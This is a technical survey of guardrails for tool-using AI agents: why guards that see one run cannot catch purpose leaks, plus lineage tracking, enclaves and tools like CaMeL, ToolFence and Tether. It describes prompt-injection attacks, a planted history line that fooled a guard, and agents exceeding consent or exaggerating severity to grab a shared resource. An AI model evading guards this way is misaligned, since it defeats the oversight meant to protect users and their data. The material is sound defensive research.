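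Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general account of policies that cannot be checked one run at a time. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty applies to the system's runs as a group. For example, a service contract might promise a mean response time of under one second across all runs. The response time of any single run does not determine whether the contract is met.

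The best-known hyperproperty in computer security is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an unauthorized user observes. Proving a violation usually requires two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets and different public outputs. If two finite runs are always enough to prove a violation of a policy, the policy is called 2-safety. More generally, a k-safety policy requires at most k finite runs, so an ordinary safety property is 1-safety.

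Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, so that anyone who collects them all can reconstruct it. Releasing one share is harmless, but the system must not release all k across its runs. A guard could enforce this by recording the shares it has released and refusing to release the last one, in effect treating many runs as one long run. The same method would work against an agent that prepares a file in one run and sends it in the next. It works less well for noninterference, because the log of past runs may not contain a second run with the same public inputs and a different secret.

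Policies of this kind can also fail when engineers connect systems that each satisfy them. Pandey and colleagues credit this observation to McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) found that several confidentiality properties usually survive when one system passes its output to another, but not when the second system also sends output back to the first. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without such feedback. Some stricter properties survive composition in general, including restrictiveness, which McCullough describes in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990).

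These theorems are about connecting whole systems, so they do not directly apply to one agent making a series of tool calls. But agents depend heavily on feedback, since the result of each tool call goes back to the model and influences the next call.

### A five-part policy for agents

In a compositional authorization failure, every action passes its local check but the whole breaks the user's policy. For Pandey and colleagues, that policy has five parts, and either one run or several runs together can break it:

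1. Intent: the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
2. Purpose: what the agent discloses depends only on information that its declared purpose authorizes it to use.
3. Provenance: outputs do not derive from untrusted sources, or from other domains, in ways the policy disallows.
4. Consent: each disclosure stays within what the user agreed to, and so do all the disclosures together.
5. Delegation: the agent uses delegated authority only after somebody has checked that it is still valid.

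A guard can check intent, consent, delegation and most of provenance by watching a single run. The exception in provenance is a rule about labeled data reaching an output, which a guard can still enforce from one run if some false alarms are acceptable. Purpose is much harder to check this way.

The paper's example is a scheduling assistant that a user asks to find a time for a team meeting. The user allows it to share when they are free or busy. The assistant can read the whole calendar, including why the user is busy. Its suggestions may depend on whether a slot is free, but must not depend on whether a busy slot holds a staff meeting or a confidential interview.

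For a run t, let low(t) be the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, hi(t) the sensitive context that the agent may read, and obs(t) what it discloses. Whoever writes the policy supplies two functions. D picks out the part of the sensitive context that the purpose authorizes, which in this case is the free/busy status of each slot. α picks out the features of a disclosure that matter to the policy, such as which slots the assistant offered, to whom, and whether it gave a reason. The purpose rule then applies to every pair of runs t and t′ that the agent could produce:

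if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

If two runs have the same ordinary inputs and the same free/busy view, the assistant must offer the same slots in both. If the offers differ, something other than the authorized information has influenced them.

### What a guard can observe

Whether a guard can catch a failure also depends on the information it receives. Pandey and colleagues arrange this information in levels and match them with eight classes of failure that the five-part policy covers. Each row in the table below adds to the information in the rows above it.

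| What the guard can observe | What it can newly catch | Classes still missed |
|---|---|---|
| The current action only | Nothing | 8 |
| An estimate of what the user wants | An action outside the task | 7 |
| Labels on data, and the declared purpose | Labeled data used for the wrong purpose | 6 |
| A record of where data came from | An output from a disallowed source | 5 |
| The user's consent for each action | One disclosure that goes beyond that consent | 4 |
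| Delegated authority and whether it is still valid | Delegated authority used without a fresh check | 3 |
| Running totals of actions and disclosures | Disclosures that together exceed the user's consent | 2 |
| Data moving between domains | Labeled data reaching a public output, with some false alarms | 1 |
| Two runs with the same purpose | A disclosure that depends on unauthorized context | 0 |

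They placed six published guardrails on this ladder based on their designs, without running the code. By this measure, asking a person to approve each tool call catches none of the eight classes. CaMeL, which tracks how data moves through a task, covers five, and Fides, which labels data and follows the labels, covers seven. None of the six compares two runs, so they all miss the last class.

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the middle rows depends on how they chose to divide up the failures. They checked the table with a program that generates small examples of each failure. The last row has a firmer basis, because they prove that no guard limited to one run can do what that row requires.

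### Why one run cannot reveal the violation

Suppose the user's calendar has a busy slot, and slots 10 and 11 are free. In one run, the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, it holds a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. The ordinary inputs and the free/busy view are the same in both runs, but the offers differ, so the two runs together break the purpose rule. A colleague who knew the assistant's habits could infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user had an interview.

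Each offer is acceptable by itself. The assistant read a calendar it was allowed to read and proposed a time when the user was free. The proof that a guard watching one run cannot catch the violation takes only a few steps:

1. Take any run t, and imagine an agent that can produce only that run.
2. The purpose rule compares pairs of the agent's runs, and the only available pair is t with itself. The disclosure in t is equal to itself, so this agent complies.
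3. A guard that stopped t for breaking the purpose rule would therefore raise a false alarm against this agent.
4. The same is true of every run, so a guard that never raises a false alarm can never stop a run for breaking this rule. It detects no violations.

This proof holds however sophisticated the guard is and however much information it has about t. The guard could read the calendar entry, see the word "interview" and follow every step the assistant took, but that wouldn't show which slot the assistant would have offered if the entry had said "staff meeting".

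The result depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant writes in its notes that it is avoiding slot 10 because of the interview. A guard that stopped it would very probably be right. But some agent might write the same note and offer slot 11 regardless of the calendar, so under the theorem's definition the guard could no longer guarantee that it never raises a false alarm. Real guards make mistakes anyway, so it is also useful to know how well a guard could do if some false alarms were allowed.

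Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for this case. Let P₀ be the distribution of runs from a compliant system and P₁ the distribution from a leaking one. The total variation distance between them, TV, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A guard's balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of violations it blocks and the share of compliant runs it allows. A guard that guesses at random scores 50%. For any guard that sees one run,

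balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

If leaking and innocent assistants produce the same mix of messages, the total variation distance (TV) between the two mixes is 0 and no guard can do better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the best possible score is 75%. So a single-run guard may catch a leak that changes how messages look, but not one that stays within the normal range.

Language models add a further difficulty because they often behave randomly. An assistant might offer slot 10 one day and slot 11 the next with the same calendar, and the change would leak nothing. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the probability of each disclosure depends on the unauthorized context. They prove that no guard can decide this reliably from one run, and that many runs provide only statistical evidence. Xu calculates that detecting a difference of size ε in the probability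 of a response takes on the order of 1/ε² repetitions. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 repetitions for a difference of 10 percentage points and 10,000 for one point.

### Tests with language models

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as guards on pairs of runs like the scheduling example. They wrote ten scenarios, with different slots, hidden reasons and wording, and tested each three times, for 30 trials per model. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the violating runs. Kimi K2.6 blocked an action in 3 of its 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials with no leak, so the blocks probably reflected general caution. In every trial, all nine models blocked an obvious violation, in which an injected instruction told the agent to forward material to an outsider.

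The results changed when the models saw both runs together. Eight of the nine caught the violation in all 30 trials, including Kimi, which had stood out in the earlier test. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which caught it in 17.

The step-by-step result is roughly what the theorem predicts, since each action was acceptable and the models had no second run to compare. The paired result is more informative because it shows that most of the models could recognize the problem once they had the necessary information. However, Pandey and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the paired test, and a model that flagged every pair with any difference would have scored just as well.

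They also built the scheduling assistant in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, and gave it a guard that checked tool permissions, purpose, provenance and consent. The guard allowed all three of the assistant's actions in both runs, but a program that compared the runs found the violation. They do not consider this a flaw in LangGraph, because any guard that checks one action at a time would have the same problem.

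None of this shows that agents actually leak information this way. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent in 80 episodes, changing only the hidden reason, and found no leaks, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. The model also resisted an injected instruction to forward material in ten episodes and stayed within a narrow limit on what it could share in another ten, but the true failure rate in each test could be as high as 26%.

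Pandey and colleagues' first analysis of the scheduling test reported a leak, but the raw outputs showed that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one of them. If they had treated wording as part of the disclosure, this innocent difference would have counted as a violation. A practical weakness of the approach is that somebody has to choose D and α for each purpose, which they concede can take substantial human judgment. The theorem holds for any choice, but if the choice is poor, an auditor who compares runs will flag the wrong things.

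### Failures that a better-informed guard can catch

Pandey and colleagues observed one agent committing a compositional authorization failure, but a guard can catch that kind from a single run. They gave a calendar task to an agent using Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model. The agent was allowed to make each disclosure individually, but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. They ran the task 60 times with each of three guards.

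| Guard | Runs in which the agent exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of disclosures | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. Checking the purpose of each action did not help because each action had a proper purpose. The guard that kept a running total stopped every failure and blocked nothing in 120 control runs where the agent did nothing wrong. A second agent, using Google's Gemma 4, never exceeded the user's consent even without a guard, so how often such failures happen depends a good deal on the model.

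A guard may also need to track where information came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which a banking agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the payee's account number appears among the past transactions. In the other, it appears only in an email that an attacker wrote. A guard therefore needs the run's history, not just the final call, to tell which transfer is legitimate.

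Kekatos and colleagues tested this idea on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection attacks. On the banking agent, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees who had not appeared in the account data caught 70% of successful attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, a drop from 11 flagged runs to 6. However, the reduction in false alarms was statistically significant when the researchers pooled 700 harmless banking runs by different models.

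If a guard relies on history, attackers can try to falsify that history. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, presenting the attacker's account as an existing payee. The guard then accepted 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. They fixed this by having the guard trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the guard caught as many attacks as before. The fix would not help if the attacker could forge a lookup or controlled the bank's own tool.

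A guard that checks agents' actions sometimes needs a fact that nobody has recorded. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) simulated two agents that each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline. They shared a resource that went to the more serious incident first. Each agent had technical permission to change the other's incident but had been told to work only on its own. Without a guard, one agent caused the other to miss its deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2. A guard that refused any action on another agent's incident reduced both figures to zero, and a language model acting as the guard left one missed deadline.

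That deadline was missed because an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident and so got the shared resource. Both guards allowed this because agents were permitted to update their own incidents. Catching it would require a reliable, independent record of each incident's severity, but not a second run. Kanchi suggests that guards should consider an action's effects as well as the resource it names, and notes that information about those effects would have to come from a source other than the agent.

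A better-informed guard could also catch the invoice leak. The raw rows, the file and the email were all part of one run, so a guard could in principle connect them through lineage tracking, but it would need records that many current systems do not keep. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit user approvals in any of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined, because the user in that benchmark gives only one instruction, at the start. A rule that requires approval before a payment cannot be tested properly on such data.

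### Options when one run is not enough

According to Pandey and colleagues, a designer who wants to detect violations of the purpose rule must accept false alarms, audit the agent offline over many runs, or compare runs while the agent is working.

A guard that accepts false alarms can block useful actions. For example, it could stop the scheduling assistant from sending anything once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar. This would prevent the leak, but it would also block almost every useful reply from an assistant that reads the calendar in full.

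Comparing runs requires actually running the agent a second time. Xu tested nine models as monitors for an assistant that serves several customers and might reveal one customer's data to another. Runs with a leak looked the same from the outside as runs without one. Given a single run, the models averaged 50.5% balanced accuracy. When Xu told them to imagine a second run and compare it with the first, they averaged 50.4%, mostly because they assumed the second run would produce the same value. A real second run raised the average to 65.8%, and adding an explicit rule for comparing the two raised it to 90%. These were older models, and newer ones may make better use of the second run, but the 50% limit on single runs in this test would still apply to them.

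The comparison also has to ignore harmless variation. When the models compared only the information the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they caught 90.4% of leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless replies, since a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. For a scheduling assistant, comparing only the offered slots would be easy, but it would miss a leak in the tone or timing of the message.

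A second run raises practical problems too. The tester has to change the private information while keeping the authorized view the same, and prevent the run from sending a real email or making a real payment. Xu also warns that a system might behave differently if it detects the test.

Pandey and colleagues suggest producing each disclosure from the authorized information alone, which would prevent violations so that they need not be detected. The part of the assistant that chooses slots would receive only the free/busy view, so its choice could not depend on the interview. This requires an extra execution and makes the assistant somewhat less useful. For instance, it couldn't leave the user a longer break after a difficult interview.

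A designer could also remove the agent's choice. If the policy required the assistant to always offer the earliest free slot, a guard with the free/busy view could check each offer from a single run. This follows from the theorem's condition that the purpose rule requires comparing runs only if the other rules leave the agent some choice about what to disclose.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives a related example. A support agent shows a language model a customer's email and a stored credential, and asks whether the email contains the credential. If the model answers yes, the agent sends the customer's order details. An attacker might write an email claiming that the customer has already passed the check, and the model might then answer yes. Each reply on its own looks like ordinary service to an honest customer. Across two runs, however, the same email obtains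 the details of customers with different credentials, which no honest email could do.

Dongol fixes this by having the model only extract a credential from the email, while ordinary code compares it with the stored one. Dongol proved, and checked the proof by computer, that no email can then pass the check for two different credentials, whatever the model does. The model can still read untidy emails, but it no longer decides who gets access.

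### What an enclave changes

None of these experiments put an agent's guard in an enclave, so applying their results to trusted hardware is an inference. An enclave can stop the infrastructure operator from altering a guard, but it does not give the guard more information about the agent. If the guard in the calendar test checked only the purpose of each action, moving it into an enclave would not help it detect that the total had become too large. It also could not determine from one run whether the scheduling assistant would have offered a different slot, because the theorem applies to every guard that observes only one run, wherever the guard is located.

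An enclave could still help a guard that relies on records of an agent's past actions. Somebody who controls an ordinary server could reset a running total or delete the record of what an agent had read. An enclave protects such records while they are in its memory, but any that are needed after a restart must be stored elsewhere.

Dongol models this problem with a device that generates one-time passwords inside Arm's TrustZone, an older kind of TEE. The device keeps a counter so that it never issues the same password twice. If it stores the counter outside the TEE, the host can return an old copy, even if the counter is encrypted and protected against alteration, and the device will issue an old password again. Dongol prevents this by keeping the counter's version number in memory that resists such replays. A guard that limits an agent's total spending or disclosures would presumably need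 similar protection, or the host could restore an earlier total.

The enclave also would not have stopped the false line planted in Kekatos and colleagues' test, because the agent was supposed to read the text containing it.

An attack on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its programs in Intel SGX enclaves, shows how an enclave can leak a secret through an operation it permits. The network keeps account balances and transfer amounts confidential. As Dongol describes it, the host had an enclave simulate a transfer without committing it to the blockchain. The result showed whether the transfer would succeed, which revealed whether the sender's balance covered the secret amount. In a stronger version, the host first replaced the sender's balance with a number it chose, so the result revealed whether the secret amount was above or below that number.

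The enclave could not distinguish a simulated transfer from a real one. Secret Network's developers responded by requiring proof that the transaction had been published on the blockchain before the enclave released the result. In Dongol's analysis, this fixes the simulation problem, but the enclave also has to verify that the balance it receives is current. As of a 2024 report on the attack, Secret Network had not added that check.

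## Controls that track a whole task, and whether they need trusted hardware

A guard that records what an agent has read, written and sent can stop many harmful sequences of calls even when each call looks harmless on its own. Some of these guards shrink the agent's permissions as the task goes on. Others follow data from file to file, or assemble the history for a person who has to approve the next step. Nearly all their designers assume that nobody can alter the guard or its records. On an ordinary server the infrastructure operator can alter both, so an enclave might help here.

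### Permissions limited to one task

The simplest of these controls gives an agent only the permissions its current task needs. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much this helps once an attack has compromised the model. Most tests run the agent again under each defense, so a better result may only mean that the model happened to behave better that time. Hagverdiyev avoided this with "paired replay". A model read content containing a hidden instruction and chose its next tool call. The testbed then submitted that same call under four kinds of credential, resetting the environment each time. One credential allowed any action on any resource. The other three allowed only what the task needed, and one of those also required proof that the sender held a private key.

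Five small open-weight models worked through 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After reading the hidden instructions, they chose 2,054 calls outside their tasks. The broad credential let 1,649 of these take effect and the three narrow ones let none, which Hagverdiyev notes is what a correctly enforced limit should do. No credential caused the service to refuse a legitimate call. The more useful result is that the models made exactly the same mistakes with every credential, and only the effects of those mistakes differed.

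Requiring a private key made no difference to harmful calls, because the calls came from the token's rightful holder. For the same reason, an enclave around the token would presumably not have helped. The study also assumes that the service checking permissions is honest, so it does not test the case where an enclave would be useful.

The limits came from lists of permitted actions and resources that the researcher wrote for each task. Such a list does not catch misuse of a permitted action or resource. In an earlier pilot, for example, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. A list would not catch the invoice leak either.

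### Permissions that shrink during the task

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, which Cloudflare published in August 2026, proposes permissions that depend on what the agent has already done. Cloudflare sells network and computing services that could run such a system. The design works like this:

1. Somebody writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system takes the template and removes anything that the user or the agent service is not allowed to do. What remains is the most the agent can ever do in that task.
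2. The agent's runtime receives a credential that expires with the task. Using it requires a key that the runtime holds and the language model never receives.
3. The runtime checks each tool call, and separate network controls limit which outside addresses the agent can reach.
4. When the agent requests protected data, the runtime holds back the response while the system removes the permissions that the policy lists for that event. It releases the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.
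5. Nothing restores those permissions during the task, and even a human approver cannot. Work that needs them has to start as a new task.

Silverlock calls this one-way narrowing the Trust Ratchet. In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. At first it may also open support cases with the processor, but the system removes that permission once the agent requests the report, which the policy classes as protected. When the agent then tries to follow an instruction hidden in a ledger to attach the full account history to a support case, the runtime blocks the attempt.

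The ratchet alone would not fix the invoice example, because the agent still has to email the auditor after reading the invoices. Another part of Silverlock's design would fix it. His finance agent has no general messaging tool and can post only a stored result in a fixed format, with a status and numeric totals but no free text. An operator could give the invoice agent a similar tool for writing to the auditor, and the tool would then enforce "summary totals only". But somebody would have to anticipate the restriction and build the tool, and the agent could no longer add a sentence explaining an odd figure.

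Silverlock reports no tests. He also says the design does not yet work for an agent shared by people with different permissions, because an answer based on one person's data might go to another.

The design does not call for a TEE, but it depends on a shared record of which permissions remain. An operator who could reset that record would restore permissions that had been removed, and one who copied the runtime's key could use the credential elsewhere. An enclave could protect both the record and the key. But the network controls probably run on other machines, and the runtime relies on their confirmations when it releases protected data. Those controls would need attestation too, or an operator could disable one and forge its confirmation.

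### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program copies or combines it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied this to agents in a system from Microsoft called Fides. One label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and another can record who may read it. If an agent makes a file z from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the people who may read z are those who may read every input:

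R(z) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₖ).

A guard can then refuse to send z to anybody outside R(z). Suppose the operator labels the raw invoice rows as readable only by the user. The label passes to report.csv, so the guard refuses to email the file to the auditor. It would also refuse to send the totals, because the agent computed them from the same rows. The policy needs an exception that releases totals but not rows. Fides could support one, because its policies can relax a label according to the data's type, such as a number in a fixed format.

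The trust label creates a similar difficulty. Once the model that plans the task has read one untrusted email, everything it proposes after that counts as untrusted, and the guard would have to block most consequential actions. Fides stores untrusted content in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the task requires reading the content, a second model with no access to tools reads it and answers in a restricted format.

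CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) enforces a stricter separation. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and another handles untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. In the invoice example, the vendor's note could not add a step to the plan because the planning model would never read it.

With suitable policies, Fides stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. When the policy checks were turned off, some attacks succeeded against every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including Fides, so hiding data behind variables was not enough by itself. It did help the agent complete more tasks with the checks on. Under those conditions, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

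CaMeL's separation seems to hinder agents more. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, found that no AgentDojo attack succeeded against it. With the model Qwen3-max and no attack, however, it completed 43.1% of tasks, compared with 66.3% for an unprotected agent, and took almost 13 times as long. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to act on information they discover along the way, and it completed no tasks. Both groups compared CaMeL with their own systems, and Zhang and colleagues had adapted it to their test setup, so the zero may partly reflect the adaptation.

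### Tracking what programs actually do

Fides and CaMeL label the inputs and outputs of known tools. A coding agent may instead write a script and run it, and nobody can reliably tell from the command which files the script will touch. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that observes what each command does by running it in a temporary copy of the file system. The guard records the command's requests to the operating system and holds any outgoing network traffic. If the policy permits what the command did, the guard makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

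The paper's main example resembles the invoice leak. An agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because the copy gave the file the inventory's label. It also blocks the upload if the agent first passes the data through several temporary files.

On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack that its tracing could follow and wrongly flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. These figures exclude attacks that broke no data-flow rule and runs that involved databases or background services, although Tether can block access to such services altogether. Tether assumes that any file a program writes contains whatever the program has read. A file of invoice totals would therefore inherit the label on the rows, so the policy would again need an exception.

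Putting only Tether's policy engine in an enclave would achieve little, because Tether relies on the host's operating system kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy to report events correctly. An operator could still feed the engine a false account of what the command did. A confidential virtual machine could prevent this by holding the kernel, the tracer and the policy engine together. The list of trusted components in *APPA* (2026), a related design, is similarly broad and includes the descriptions of each tool and the code that cleans or converts data.

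### Checking values against the user's request

ToolFence limits the values an agent may use as well as the tools. Before the task starts, a language model with access only to the user's request and trusted tool descriptions lists the permitted actions. For each action, the list specifies where sensitive values such as the recipient must come from, at what stage the action may happen and how many times. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list. If the user asks for a $100 payment to BillPay, the agent may pay BillPay $100 once. It cannot pay somebody named in a malicious document or pay BillPay twice. The limit on repeat payments would have prevented the duplicate payment in Hagverdiyev's pilot.

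A permission list written in advance often omits a step the task turns out to need. ToolFence lets the agent request the missing permission, which another isolated model approves or rejects. In one test, removing this option reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no defense. Removing the checks on values raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

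With Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero. It completed only 2 percentage points fewer tasks when there were no attacks, and took 1.63 times as long. It did much worse on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over several records so that the harmful step looks like a normal part of the work. There it cut successful attacks from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li, Cao and Xiao attribute some of these failures to the reviewing model, which sometimes granted overly broad permissions.

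Zhang and colleagues try to find such mistakes before an agent starts work. Their system, ActGov, describes each proposed call with a fixed set of facts, such as whether the recipient came from untrusted text and whether the user still has to approve something. A language model drafts rules about these facts, and a solver searches for a counterexample:

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

Here r is a possible combination of facts, v is the verdict, P is the rules and A is a security requirement. The solver uses the formula to check whether any valid combination of facts leads the rules to a verdict that breaks the requirement. If it shows that none does, the rules meet the requirement in every case the facts can describe. The proof does not establish that the facts are right, and a language model supplies some of them during a task.

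No AgentDojo attack succeeded against ActGov with any of four models, and at most 0.7% of AgentDyn attacks did. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and no attacks, ActGov reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed from 76.7% to 60.0%. The share fell to 10.0% when Zhang and colleagues used rules developed for AgentDojo on AgentDyn. With those rules, ActGov still stopped every attack, but mostly by refusing unfamiliar work.

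Both designs assume that an attacker cannot change the guard. ActGov's rules would suit attestation well, because a customer could use a measurement to confirm that the running rules are the ones the solver checked. ToolFence is harder to protect this way because, in its tests, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the list of permissions and reviewed additions to it. If an outside company runs that model, an enclave around the guard does not stop the company from changing what the model approves.

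### Showing a person what an action would complete

Many agents ask for approval before doing anything consequential, but the request usually describes only the next step. In the invoice example, the agent would ask the user to approve sending report.csv to the auditor, which sounds fine. Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, assigned 20 to each of four interfaces, and had each person make 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's policy.

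The first interface gave a short description of the action, and the second added the action's exact details. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps in order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them, showing for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor.

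| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of linked consequences over the full log is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with linked consequences (95% credible interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Where the violation depended on several intermediate steps, the linked display gave no advantage, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface.

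Even with the best interface, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they knew they were reviewing an agent's proposals. An office worker who approves hundreds of harmless requests for every bad one may pay less attention. Silverlock compares this with User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that people stopped reading the prompts. He would reserve approval for new task templates and a few high-risk actions.

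The linked display relies on a monitor that tracks lineage. When the agent writes a file, the monitor records the operation that produced it and every input as a possible source. It then compares this history with the user's restriction and reports that the action is allowed, that it violates the restriction, or that the records are too incomplete to tell. In a separate test, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and lacked the evidence to judge six. It raised false alerts in 5 of 120 harmless cases.

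The monitor needed the history to catch most cumulative violations, which show up only in relation to earlier steps. The full monitor caught 86.2% of them, compared with 60.0% without the links between files and 20.0% without any memory of earlier steps.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking a person. For an agent using Llama 3.1 8B, the share of malicious runs in which an unsafe action took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Results for a second small model were similar. The researchers suggest leaving clear cases to the monitor and asking a person when its evidence is incomplete.

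They assume an attacker who can plant text but cannot change the policy, the recorder or the blocking mechanism. An enclave could also stop the infrastructure operator from changing them. Human approval would also require the user's device to connect directly to the attested enclave, because an operator who controls the web page could otherwise show the user a false description of what they are approving or forge the click.

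### The invoice example in five set-ups

Nobody has tested these controls with and without an enclave against both kinds of attacker. The table below therefore shows what should happen in the invoice example, assuming that the hardware is sound and that the guard, if there is one, holds the only mail token. In the enclave versions, the agent, the guard and the guard's records are inside the enclave, and a key service releases the token only to the approved code.

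| Set-up | A hidden instruction misleads the agent | The infrastructure operator tampers with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave only | The agent emails the raw rows | There is no guard to tamper with; the operator cannot take the token, but nothing restricts the agent |
| Per-action check | The agent emails the raw rows, because the tool and recipient are both permitted | The operator can loosen the rules, or take the token and send anything to anybody |
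| Per-action check in an enclave | The agent emails the raw rows, as before | The operator cannot change the rules or take the token, but the rules still permit the leak |
| Lineage tracking | The guard connects report.csv with the raw rows and refuses, if its records are complete | The operator can delete that connection or remove the guard, and the rows go out |
| Lineage tracking in an enclave | The guard refuses, on the same condition | The operator can stop the machine but cannot alter the guard or its records in memory |

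Only lineage tracking changes the outcome for the hidden instruction; adding an enclave never does. On an ordinary server, lineage tracking works only while the operator is honest.

The last row has two further conditions. Records that the guard stores outside the enclave need protection against an operator who restores an older copy, and the guard must identify each file correctly. If the invoices come from a file server that the operator controls, the operator could supply the raw rows under the name of a public document, and the enclave would then preserve an incorrect history.

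### What these controls cost

False refusals are the most visible drawback. Guards that rely on history refuse more when the history has gaps. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of the monitor's records, it caught only 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies of authorization almost always leave out the false refusal rate, even though a guard that refuses everything would get a perfect security score.

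Someone also has to write the policies, and *SPA* (2026) points out that the more expressive designs depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete, whereas a simple label system applies one rule everywhere. Zhang and colleagues used ten rounds of drafting with human review for their main results. Having a language model write the policy saves labor, but Surapani and colleagues see a circularity if the model writes its own restrictions, because a manipulated prompt could then produce a permissive policy. ToolFence reduces this risk by keeping untrusted content away from the model that drafts the list. This did not help in five test cases where the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord".

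Silverlock would use the record of past refusals to improve templates for later tasks, with a person approving each change. He warns against widening a permission just because agents keep requesting it, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

A third problem is that an agent may be able to bypass the guard. Surapani and colleagues describe a tradeoff in where to put it. A guard close to the model has the most information about the task, but it misses calls that take another route. A check at the mail service covers every message, but the only information available to it may be a valid token and a permitted address. They recommend several guards in different places.

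An enclave that holds the only credential can help block these other routes, though an ordinary sandbox can do much the same against a misled agent if the host can be trusted. The enclave does not make policies easier to write or refusals more accurate. It may also slow corrections, because if the rules are part of the measured image, every rule change produces a new measurement that customers and key services have to approve.

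### Why limits on accumulated actions remain unsolved

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for agent authorization and rated ten families of mechanisms against them. For six of the requirements, at least one family offered substantial or complete coverage within its intended scope. The seventh, which they call an aggregation bound, limits what an agent may learn or disclose through many permitted actions. Only two families, information-flow control and provenance records, covered it, and both did so partially. None of the three example systems they examined, including one based on Amazon's Bedrock Agents, had an aggregation bound.

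Guards can already enforce limits by counting. Omega's policies can limit the number of calls, ToolFence limits how many times each permission can be used, and Pandey and colleagues' running total stopped every excessive disclosure in their calendar test. These limits work when there is something to count, but Surapani and colleagues are concerned with what an agent can infer. An assistant that reads a user's calendar, location, email and contacts might work out a relationship that appears in none of them. A lineage record would show that the conclusion came from four permitted sources, but not whether the task justified drawing it.

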